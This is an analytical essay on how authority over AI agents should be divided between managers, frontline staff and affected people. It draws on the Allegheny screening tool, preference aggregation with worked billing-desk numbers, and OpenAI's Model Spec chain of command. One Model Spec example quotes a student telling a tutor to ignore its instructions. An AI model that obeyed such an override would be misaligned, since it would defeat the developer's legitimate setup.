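Studies of racial gaps seem to contradict each other. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities,"* Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had investigated every child with a high score, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who had the tool but could overrule it investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) explained that a prison sentence from ten years ago had nothing to do with what was going on today.

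Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined whether the gap shrank after the county introduced the tool, and found that it did, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports about Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. The effects were concentrated among the highest-risk reports, where the software recommends an investigation by default. They object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

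Both findings can be true, because staff with the tool may be fairer than either staff without it or the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues have a stake in the result, since Allegheny County lists two of the three among the team that developed the tool. But Stapleton and colleagues had to revise their own accuracy figures. They first found the tool more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county sent them corrected data, the workers scored higher, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

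They were also cautious because accuracy here means accuracy at predicting removals. They wrote that grading screeners on this means judging them at "a game they are not actually playing". The county's own evaluation has a similar weakness. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision not to investigate as a success if nobody reported the child again within two months. A screener's sound decision would therefore count as a mistake if a vengeful parent rang again after six weeks.

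The strongest evidence on the commissioner's side avoids this problem because it measures an outcome the model does not predict. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that when Grimon and Mills randomized screening teams' access to scores, fewer children went to hospital with injuries if teams had access. Hospital visits are much closer to what people mean by child safety than the outcome the model predicts. The results suggest that the score let workers concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. If so, the tool helped workers assess child safety even though it was built to predict the wrong outcome, as long as they remained free to look beyond the score.

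The Allegheny case has at least two of the gaps. The model had no information about the visiting relative, which was a knowledge gap because any manager would want that information. Another gap concerns priorities: how much a child's risk over the next two years should count against a weak allegation today. The parents also have a great deal to lose, whichever definition prevails.

The tool is still in use, according to the county's website, which now describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years, a looser description than removal by a court. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses data for human rights work, wrote that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Department of Justice had become concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities. In April 2026 NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group hostile to the tool, reported that a federal judge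 had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are people, and the judge's refusal to dismiss the case is not a ruling on the tool.

### A bank and its voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank wanted fewer calls to reach its staff, and said the bot had reduced them by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

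The bank backed down in August, Bloomberg and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported. It apologised to the staff, offered them the choice of keeping their jobs, and admitted that its assessment had not adequately accounted for all the relevant business considerations. It did not publish the call figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well the bot worked.

Both sides' claims could be true. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by 3,000 for an unrelated reason, such as a change in fees or a wave of scams. In that case the bot worked and the staffing forecast was wrong. Alternatively, customers may have called back after an unsatisfactory conversation with the bot, as the woman with the doubled bill did, and the bank may have counted each of those conversations as a call saved. The people answering the phones could have told the bank which explanation was right, or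 at least that they were no less busy.

That part looks like a knowledge gap, and the bank's admission supports this. But the bank and its staff had conflicting interests over the jobs, because the bank would have kept the savings while 45 employees bore the losses. The bank also reversed its decision during a public dispute before a tribunal. It may have learned that it needed the staff, or it may have found that dismissing them hurt it more than it had expected, and an apology would probably read the same either way.

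### What chosen failures can prove

Like the studies of office clerks and copier technicians, these cases are skewed towards problems, so they don't show how often a system built to a manager's definition will fail. Some succeed, as R1 did, and the Boston bar-code system reduced errors even though nurses elsewhere worked around such systems.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge staff warnings. After a collapse it is easy to find a member of staff who warned of it, but staff also warn of disasters that never happen, and hardly anyone goes back to count those. London's control staff were right, but we can't say how seriously a manager should have taken them without knowing how many control rooms were equally worried in cities where the new system worked.

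Even so, London shows that a system can perform as its designers intended and still not do the job, and CONFIG shows that staff may not use a tool even when it is accurate. For conclusions beyond these, the better evidence comes from comparisons within a case, such as Allegheny's faulty scores or the randomly assigned access to scores in Grimon and Mills's county, where researchers could see the effect of one change while the rest stayed much the same.

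In most of these workplaces, practitioners were also still there to act as a buffer. London gave its system the most freedom to act on its own, and harm followed within hours. But London's system was also the worst prepared, so the absence of allocators alone cannot explain how quickly it collapsed.

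## Arguments over who should define the task

People who think the commissioner should define a task often argue that the commissioner is held responsible for the results. When London's ambulance dispatch system collapsed, for example, the chairman of the ambulance board resigned, although the control room staff knew far more than he did about sending ambulances. Opponents cite the staff's knowledge and add that practitioners also have to answer for results.

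### The commissioner's claim

An employer is legally responsible for much of what its staff and its systems do at work. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a man because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a utility has to pay when its billing agent gives bad advice, it seems unfair to let anyone but the utility decide what the agent tells people.

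The utility needs a veto because it is liable, but its liability doesn't explain why the manager should write all the other rules. She could forbid refunds above £200 and let the clerks draft the rest. Hospitals similarly leave treatment to doctors, even though they may have to pay for the doctors' mistakes.

A manager can also see how one person's work affects another's. A supply chain analyst interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) complained about people who ignored the AI system's output, because "it breaks everything for everyone else." A clerk who spends forty minutes with one household does not hear the callers who hang up in the meantime. The manager sees every call, including those, but knows only one or two facts about each. She is therefore well placed to decide how long the queue may grow, but not when an account is settled.

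Consistency is another reason to let one person define the task, since two customers in the same position should get the same answer from any clerk. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public, and gave examples of how arbitrary they can be. Prison guards, for instance, filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which might mean only a dirty look. Lipsky sympathised with such officials but thought that at their worst they gave in to favouritism and stereotypes.

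An AI agent that applied one written rule to every caller would remove much of this variation, but if the rule were bad, it would affect every caller. Besides, as Lipsky observed, people want officials to make allowances as well as to be impartial. He described the same conflict among reformers. Some health planners wrote fixed procedures so that untrained staff could dispatch ambulances efficiently, while others wanted to replace untrained admissions clerks with professionals who would notice more.

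In public bodies, the commissioner can also claim a democratic mandate. The political scientist Herman Finer argued in 1941 that elected representatives should direct public servants in as much detail as was technically feasible, because officials who follow their own idea of the public good answer to nobody. His opponent, Carl Friedrich, thought modern government was too technical for that and put more trust in officials' professional standards. At the time, no legislature could have supervised every interview in a welfare office. AI agents make this kind of supervision much more feasible, because an agent can apply an instruction to every case and record what it did.

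However, the mandate belongs to elected officials, who delegate it through several layers to the person who orders the software. Voters in Allegheny County presumably want the county to protect children, but no election has settled how to weigh a child's risk over two years against a weak allegation today. A private utility has no such mandate, and its manager's authority comes from ownership and contracts.

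### When practitioners overrule a formula

Leaving decisions to practitioners can also produce worse results than following a rule. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as which patients would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reached the same conclusion from 136 studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians came close or did better in the rest.

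These comparisons concern how well people combine a given set of facts. Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose it predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Practitioners say they notice facts like this, as the Allegheny workers did with the visiting relative who was missing from the model's data. Whether they should overrule the model depends partly on how often they are right when they think they have noticed such a fact.

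Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) investigated this in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Staff typically left after about three months, and several weeks of that time went on paid training. The firms therefore bought an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could still choose whom to hire. After a site introduced the test, its new staff stayed about 25% longer.

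Hoffman and colleagues then examined about 91,000 hires by 445 recruiters. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they had seen something the test missed, those who made the most exceptions should have had the best results.

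The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which the higher-rated applicant turned the job down. But recruiters hired some of the passed-over applicants a month or more later, and these people stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired before them. Recruiters also didn't seem to be choosing people who would leave early but work faster, since exceptions brought no clear gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

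In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when judges in a large American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations about which defendants to release before trial, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, and counted how many failed to appear in court or were arrested again. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate how defendants whom a judge had jailed would have behaved if released.

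The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides will be right everywhere, because the right policy depends on how skilled the decision-makers are.

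Discretion can also improve results when supervision is part of the problem. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 600 officials who buy supplies for the government of Punjab, in Pakistan. The experiment shifted authority to these officials from the monitors who oversaw their purchases. This autonomy cut prices by 9% without reducing quality, and the effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

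In all three settings, the researchers could take the goal as given. The firms wanted staff who stayed, the government wanted lower prices for the same goods, and the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The studies therefore apply to disagreements that come from gaps in knowledge. They support limiting discretion in repetitive decisions with measurable results, at least for people whose exceptions turn out badly. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to more skilled work.

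In a priority gap, by contrast, a recruiter might hire red-rated applicants because they badly need the wages, knowing that they will leave sooner but thinking the hires worthwhile. The study would count her decisions as mistakes. Her employer could still be entitled to overrule her, but that would rest on the employer's authority, not on any error in her predictions.

### The practitioner's claim

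The best tenth of the bail judges show that practitioners can have useful knowledge of a case. Two bank branch managers told Lee and colleagues about loan applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the automated lending system had not fully taken these circumstances into account, but they had little opportunity to correct it or record what they knew. The managers may have been wrong, as most of the judges were, but the bank would have trouble finding out because its system left so little room for this information.

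Some practitioners also have duties that their employer did not create and cannot cancel. A doctor must act in the patient's interest, and a lawyer must keep a client's confidences, however the software is set up. If a hospital's AI system recommends discharging patients early when beds are short, a doctor who objects is acting on a professional duty, not just a preference. The argument is weaker for the billing clerks, who have no professional code, only a shared sense of how to treat people decently.

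Professional standards can also be self-serving. Lipsky thought officials wanted to serve people, but also to get through their caseload, avoid threats and keep their autonomy. Similarly, the clerks' idea of a good call may partly reflect which calls are pleasant to take.

Practitioners can also argue that they should have a say because they must answer for the results. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers and classified the AI systems these workers used by who made the decision and who had to account for it. For six doctors, AI was an *assistant* that might flag an abnormality on a scan, but the doctor made the final decision and took responsibility for it. For five bank staff, it was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain the outcome. For the other five, who included two crew members at chains and a recruiting director, it was a *manager*,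 because everyone expected them to follow its schedule or recommendation.

The bank staff had the most awkward position, because customers ask them, rather than the system, why they were turned down. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and said he could only apologise. Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes although the authority to decide has moved to the AI system.

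The study was small, and each of the three roles came from a different field, so the doctors' needs may have differed from the bankers' for reasons unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues also did not interview the people who chose the systems. Those people matter because a lending system has no authority of its own. Someone at the bank approved how it selects borrowers, and the counter staff answer for that person's decision as much as for the system's output.

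It seems fair that people who must answer for a decision should have some power over it, but this principle alone does not determine who should have both responsibilities. Instead of giving loan officers more power, the bank could stop making them explain rejections. It could send each rejected customer a letter with the reasons and the phone number of someone who can change the outcome. Loan officers would then have no grievance about accountability, though they might still know something useful about the customer.

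Giving practitioners the right to overrule a system may not be enough to restore their authority. The recruiting director could depart from the AI's recommendation, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The economist Alex Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made 30% to 40% more lenient bail decisions in marginal cases. She attributes this to the recommendation reducing judges' liability for mistakes. A practitioner who follows a system can put some of the blame for a mistake on it, but one who wrongly overrules it may have to take all the blame.

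### Patients, customers and parents

The woman with the doubled bill could object to both sides. The manager believes customers want short queues and the clerks believe customers want settled accounts, but nobody has asked her. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss ways to give more say to people whom an AI system affects. Developers could give extra weight to the judgements of those it might harm most, as a matter of justice or because these people tend to know more about the harm. Sometimes a group could have a veto, so that copyright holders, for example, might be able to stop a model from copying their stories even if most users would enjoy the copies. Patients already have a strong veto of this kind, since neither the hospital nor the surgeon may normally operate on a competent adult who refuses.

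Such a veto works best when a decision mainly affects one person. At the billing desk, a caller who needs a long conversation delays the other customers waiting behind her. In Allegheny County, a parent and a child may need opposite things, and the child may be too young to say anything. Many of the people affected also can't be consulted in advance, because next year's struggling customers don't yet know they will struggle. Somebody has to speak for them, and both the manager and the clerks claim to do so already. Customers can more easily insist on particular limits, such as no disconnection without a warning, than define the whole task.

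### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues suggest aligning an AI system with the norms of its social role, rather than starting with whose preferences it should satisfy. People's preferences change with circumstances, and people often adapt them to what is available. Under their approach, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, leaving hard choices to that person, and perhaps refusing to harm others on their behalf.

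They argue that developers already do much of this but describe it as learning human preferences. The people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they would personally like. The model learns an approximation of those standards from their ratings.

At the billing desk, a role norm might require the agent to explain bills correctly, deal with any problem it can see will recur, and not press people for money they don't have. The manager's wish for short calls would then count only to the extent that speed is part of good service, and the same standard would apply to the clerks' habits.

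But someone has to write these norms, and the manager and the clerks disagree about who that should be. Managers write job descriptions, professional bodies write codes of conduct, and each may favour its own side. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. On the more demanding version of their view, which draws on the moral theory of *contractualism*, each of these people should receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Negotiation has a practical advantage over combining everyone's preferences into a single score, because the parties can agree on a limited set of requirements without deciding how many minutes of waiting are as bad as £100 of household debt. For example, the manager and the clerks could probably agree at once that the agent must not mislead callers.

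They would have more difficulty with a rule that the agent should be prompt and considerate, since both sides could accept the words and still disagree about Monday's call. When people can't agree, Tan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system if this does little harm to others. Separate systems would not help the utility, which has one queue and one budget. A hypothetical agreement could help, but somebody has to work out its terms. If the manager's project team does this, or leaves it to the model, the clerks could find they had supposedly agreed to terms they had never seen.

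Tan and colleagues recognise that an agreement is fair only under certain conditions, such as a fair starting position for bargaining. They add that when an AI system exercises power over people, its standards should also be legitimate. Clerks who expect the agent to replace them have a weak bargaining position over what it should do, and how weak depends partly on their legal rights. Role norms can narrow a priority gap by requiring both sides to give reasons that others could accept, but in a conflict of interests the stronger party can still write the norms to suit itself.

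### Ends for managers, cases for practitioners

In many organisations, managers decide what a service is for and how much it may cost, and practitioners decide individual cases within those limits. The utility could do the same by setting a target for the queue and a limit on credit, letting the clerks write the agent's rules on estimated bills, and having the agent pass unusual cases to them. This would use both the manager's view of the whole service and the clerks' knowledge of accounts.

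Managers can also check practitioners' decisions afterwards instead of approving each one beforehand. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the Punjab experiment, recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases later. It also acknowledges that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job.

This arrangement works well if the goal is clear enough to guide decisions. In the accounting office that Suchman studied, everybody knew what it meant to pay a supplier correctly, so the clerk and her supervisor could decide for themselves how to reconstruct the missing page. But Lipsky argued that public services often lack a clear goal, because legislators who cannot resolve a conflict may pass it on to the agency that carries out the law. For example, welfare offices are supposed to support people and also reduce their dependence on support, and the police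 are supposed both to keep order and to enforce the law.

Adding rules does not necessarily help. Welfare regulations were so long and contradictory that staff could apply them only selectively. Police officers likewise could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose, and their combined choices amounted to a policy on whom the police arrest. Lipsky concluded that street-level officials make policy while applying it.

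Lipsky's account of American veterans' hospitals shows how decisions about individual cases can change the goal. Congress wanted the hospitals to treat poor veterans, but also to control costs strictly and avoid competing with private doctors. The hospitals therefore could not treat outpatients, except to prepare them for an expected admission, for example with blood tests before surgery. Few of the veterans whom doctors put on the pre-admission list were admitted. When a new policy allowed outpatient treatment, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that doctors had been using the list to treat people who needed care but not a hospital bed.

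Each of those decisions could pass for a clinical judgement about one patient, which divided authority leaves to practitioners. Together they overrode Congress's wish to leave outpatient care to private doctors. The hospital doctors may well have been right about what veterans needed, but they were deciding what the hospitals were for as well as how to treat people.

The billing desk could have the same problem. Suppose the manager decides that the utility should help customers in genuine hardship and lets the clerks judge who qualifies. About 3,000 households might get instalment plans if the clerks include anyone who has missed two payments, but only 400 if they require proof of lost income. The clerks' interpretation of "genuine hardship" would determine most of the policy's cost and whom it helped. The manager could define hardship more precisely, but then she would be deciding in advance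 about customers whose circumstances she does not know.

Researchers have debated how much discretion frontline officials still have. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes the view that managers have eliminated this discretion through procedures, budgets and surveillance, but defends Lipsky's doubt that management can make public services run that smoothly. AI agents could reduce frontline discretion much further, because an agent can check every case against every rule. When the rules conflict, someone still has to decide which should prevail. That may be the person who writes the prompt, or the model may decide without anyone noticing there was a choice.

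A decision that 200 clerks made in slightly different ways can thus become a single decision for all customers. A single decision is easier to examine and debate if people know about it. But the manager can no longer compare the clerks and discover that some had a better approach.

In an essay for Rorotoko, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka questions the usual practice of choosing policies first and then deciding how to carry them out. He points out that the public is quick to blame frontline officials for working under constraints that it has largely imposed itself, including their budgets. Seeing what happens when officials meet citizens may lead people to reconsider their priorities. The billing manager could likewise treat her definition of hardship as provisional and review it with the clerks once they had seen whom the agent helped and whom it refused.

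Such a review works only if the records include the people who did not fit the rule. An automated system that strictly enforced the veterans' hospitals' original rule would have listed only patients whom doctors really expected to admit. The hospitals would have followed Congress's policy more closely, but it would have been harder to see how many veterans needed outpatient care.

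## How one AI system can serve several principals

A manager and her clerks can review a hardship rule together, but a single agent takes the next call and must choose whether to book a meter reading. If the utility treats both the manager and the clerks as principals, someone has to decide how the agent should combine their preferences. The agent could weight each person's preferences and add them up, or it could rank the people and follow the highest-ranked first.

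### Adding up preferences

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the general problem as choosing the permitted action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here U₁(a) is the value of action a to the first principal, w₁ is how much that principal counts, and so on for all n principals. An action is permitted if it breaks none of the fixed rules, such as a ban on showing one customer's account to another customer.

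The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for a sum of this kind in 1955. He proved, roughly, that a group's choices must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each of its members choose consistently under uncertainty, and if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. His theorem does not specify what the weights should be, and Yang and colleagues assume that someone outside the system has set them.

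The billing desk again has twelve units of effort a day to divide between speed (s), preventing repeat calls (r) and spotting hardship (h). This time the manager and the clerks value the goals differently:

Manager: 2√s + √r + √h

Clerks: √s + 2√r + √h

Both sides know what each division of effort achieves, so this is purely a priority gap. If a goal has weight w and already has x units of effort, a little more effort adds value at the rate w ÷ (2√x). The best division makes this rate the same for all three goals, so effort should be proportional to the square of the weight. The manager's squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, so she would divide the twelve units 8, 2 and 2. If the manager and the clerks count equally, the agent averages their weights to get 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

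| Whose weights | Speed | Repeat calls | Hardship | Manager's value | Clerks' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8.49 | 7.07 |
| Clerks' | 2 | 8 | 2 | 7.07 | 8.49 |
| Average | 4.91 | 4.91 | 2.18 | 8.12 | 8.12 |

Under the compromise, each side loses only 0.36 compared with getting its own way, and gains 1.05 compared with letting the other side decide. The loss is small because of diminishing returns. The manager's seventh and eighth units of speed add little for her, and the clerks can put them to better use. However, some decisions have no middle option. A customer who has missed two instalments either gets a third chance or doesn't, so averaging can at most settle how many such customers get one.

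The average also depends on the two sides using the same units. If the manager multiplied all her weights by ten, to 20, 10 and 10, her favourite division would still be 8, 2 and 2, because it depends only on the proportions between her weights. But averaging the new weights with the clerks' would give a division of about 7.5, 2.4 and 2.1, close to her favourite. No measurement can establish that a point of her value equals a point of theirs, so somebody has to choose the scale.

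Somebody also has to decide who counts as one party. The table counts the clerks together as one principal, with the same weight as the manager. If each of 200 clerks had as much weight as the manager, her preferences would hardly affect the result. Counting each of the utility's customers as well would leave the clerks with little influence too.

An agent can also combine views without such numbers, by drafting a text that people accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that groups with different opinions on moral and political questions would endorse. A second model predicted how much each member would like a draft, and the researchers combined these predictions into a group score. Participants preferred the model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members'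 opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements reflected the opinions supplied and were not just agreeable generalities. But a shared statement on billing would still need a rule for cases where the wording allows either choice.

### Ranking people

Under strict priority, the agent does whatever is best for the highest-ranked principal and considers the next one's preferences only to break ties. This doesn't require measuring the manager's and the clerks' preferences on a common scale. Mathematicians call the rule *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

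When the rule is applied to complete preferences, the clerks' wishes never make any difference, because the manager has one favourite division. The agent would refuse to move 0.2 units from speed to repeat calls, even though the move would leave her only 0.002 worse off and the clerks 0.10 better off.

People usually give instructions rather than complete preferences, though, and these leave some choices to other people. In many workplaces, managers set some requirements and let workers decide the rest. Suppose the manager requires at least six units on speed and lets the clerks allocate the remainder. The clerks would put 4.8 units into repeat calls and 1.2 into hardship. The manager's value would be 8.19 and the clerks' 7.93, close to the result of averaging.

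How well the clerks do depends on how much room she leaves them. If she knows how they will use it and considers only her own value, she will require about 8.3 units of speed, which gives her a value of 8.34 and the clerks 7.19. She ranks first in both cases, and the clerks do much better in one only because she requires less.

### The reward for exaggerating

Averaging works as intended only if people report their weights honestly. Suppose the clerks say that repeat calls matter four times as much as speed, when they actually consider them twice as important. The agent averages the clerks' reported weights of 1, 4 and 1 with the manager's and puts 7.9 units into repeat calls. Measured by the clerks' true weights, their value rises from 8.12 to 8.43, and the manager's value falls to 7.31.

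The manager can do the same by reporting 4, 1 and 1. The table below lists her value first and the clerks' second, both calculated from their true weights.

| | Clerks honest | Clerks exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager honest** | 8.12, 8.12 | 7.31, 8.43 |
| **Manager exaggerates** | 8.43, 7.31 | 8.01, 8.01 |

The manager and the clerks each do better by exaggerating, whatever the other side does, but if both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if both had been honest. Hardship then gets 0.89 units instead of 2.18, even though it is the one goal they agree on and neither lies about it, because each side inflates some other goal.

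The utility could give each side the same fixed total of points to distribute, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the clerks had to scale their exaggerated report down to the same total as the manager's, they would still get 8.37 and leave her with 7.65.

Few workplaces will ask people to enter weights for their goals, but people also have reason to exaggerate when an agent learns from their ratings and corrections. A clerk who wants more meter readings can mark every failure to book one as serious. The manager can write "top priority" in the system prompt beside a target she cares about only moderately.

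*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang and colleagues, studies this problem for machines that learn what people want by watching them. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts on behalf of a person whose payoffs it doesn't know at first. With several people, the robot has to learn each one's payoffs, and any of them may act to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues analysed a version in which people first choose among some options and receive the payoffs, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person who picks an option she doesn't want, in order to influence the robot, still receives that option's payoff. They examined how far this discourages people from misleading the robot.

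At the billing desk, the loss from faking their weights might not discourage the clerks for long. Suppose the agent learns their weights by watching them run the desk for a month. To fake weights of 1, 4 and 1, the clerks would have to put 10.7 of the twelve units into repeat calls, which would lower their own value by 0.32 a day. Once the agent took over and averaged the faked weights with the manager's true ones, the clerks would gain 0.31 a day. They would come out ahead if the agent then ran for much more than a month, and most employers would expect it to run for years.

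A better way of combining reports cannot solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure with no element of chance and at least three possible outcomes either makes one person a dictator or leaves room for strategic behaviour. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar theorem about voting. Strict priority makes the top-ranked person the dictator, and she has no reason to lie to an agent that will do as she asks.

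The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences at all, but some simpler disputes can be settled in a way that gives nobody a reason to lie. Suppose the only question were how many minutes a call may last, and each person had a favourite length and disliked others more the further they were from it. The utility could then collect everyone's favourite and use the middle one, and nobody could gain by misreporting theirs. But with one manager and 200 clerks, the clerks would always choose the length, so the method doesn't settle how much say each person should have.

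### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, uses a ranking called the chain of command. OpenAI published the latest version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) set out these levels, from highest to lowest.

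| Level | Who sets it | Example at the billing desk |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, with no exceptions | Don't help anyone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, for particular products or users | Take extra care with users under 18 |
| Developer | The customer who builds on the model | Keep billing calls short |
| User | The person talking to the agent | Explain my bill step by step |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can change | Keep a professional tone |

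An instruction applies unless it conflicts with one from a higher level or with a later one from the same level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that gives hints but no solutions. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, but the model should keep giving hints.

OpenAI chose this arrangement partly out of modesty about its own role. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It also argues that more intelligent models would still need written rules, because intelligence does not tell a model which trade-offs to make between values. At the billing desk, for example, even a highly intelligent model would need to be told how to weigh a minute's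 wait against a household's debt.

Most of the difficulty for the billing agent comes from what its instructions leave out. OpenAI wants its models to look for the intent behind an instruction, and the 2026 version of its Model Spec gives this more prominence. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. If the intent is unclear, the 2025 version tells the model to make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask a question. When the model is acting rather than just talking, it should lean towards caution and avoid irreversible harm. It should resolve ambiguity by considering the overall purpose and what the higher authority would want.

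The 2026 version adds limits on guessing. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. In one of the article's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask when a supplier's bank details have changed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead point out a consequence the person may have overlooked and let them decide. The same approach applies to instructions from developers.

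An agent following these rules would treat the manager's call-length target sensibly. It would not hang up on callers, and it might work out that a utility wants correct bills. It could also warn the manager that people with repeated estimates keep ringing back, which is the help she needs if she has a knowledge gap. But it would need a way to reach her, and a customer service agent normally talks only to callers, who can't do much about a flawed target.

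Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The changed bank details are one of them, since nearly everyone would want the agent to ask. A more useful example would show an agent that could follow a manager's target exactly without breaking any rule and still leave a customer with a problem the target doesn't cover.

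OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI reports that in its own tests against an earlier version of the Spec, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with improvements in respecting the chain of command, though GPT-5 Thinking had scored 89%.

### Where clerks fit in the chain

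The commissioner corresponds roughly to the developer and the practitioner to the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the intended roles: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. This suits a bank where head office decides what an agent is for and sets it up, and branch staff decide what to ask it.

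At the billing desk, the user is the woman whose bill has doubled. As in Anthropic's scheme, the clerks who pick up her second call are third parties with no place in the ranking. OpenAI's 2025 version tells models to consider the plausible goals of third parties when interpreting an instruction, and to prefer actions that cause little disruption to people who aren't users. That could give an agent some reason not to send every angry caller to the clerks. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has since moved the principle on side effects from the root level to the user level, where a developer's explicit instruction can override it.

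The manager may not be the developer either. If the utility buys its agent from a software company, that company may write the developer's message and sell the same agent to thirty other utilities. The manager's settings then reach the model in whatever form the software company has provided. An engineer there with no experience with billing could end up with more authority over the agent than the manager who ordered it.

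Levels also don't resolve conflicts between two people at the same level. If a morning clerk tells a shared agent to offer instalments after one missed payment and an afternoon clerk tells it to wait for two, the agent follows the later instruction. That rule makes sense when one person changes her mind, but between two people it favours whoever spoke last. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had only one role for all users, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests in that role and label them with names.

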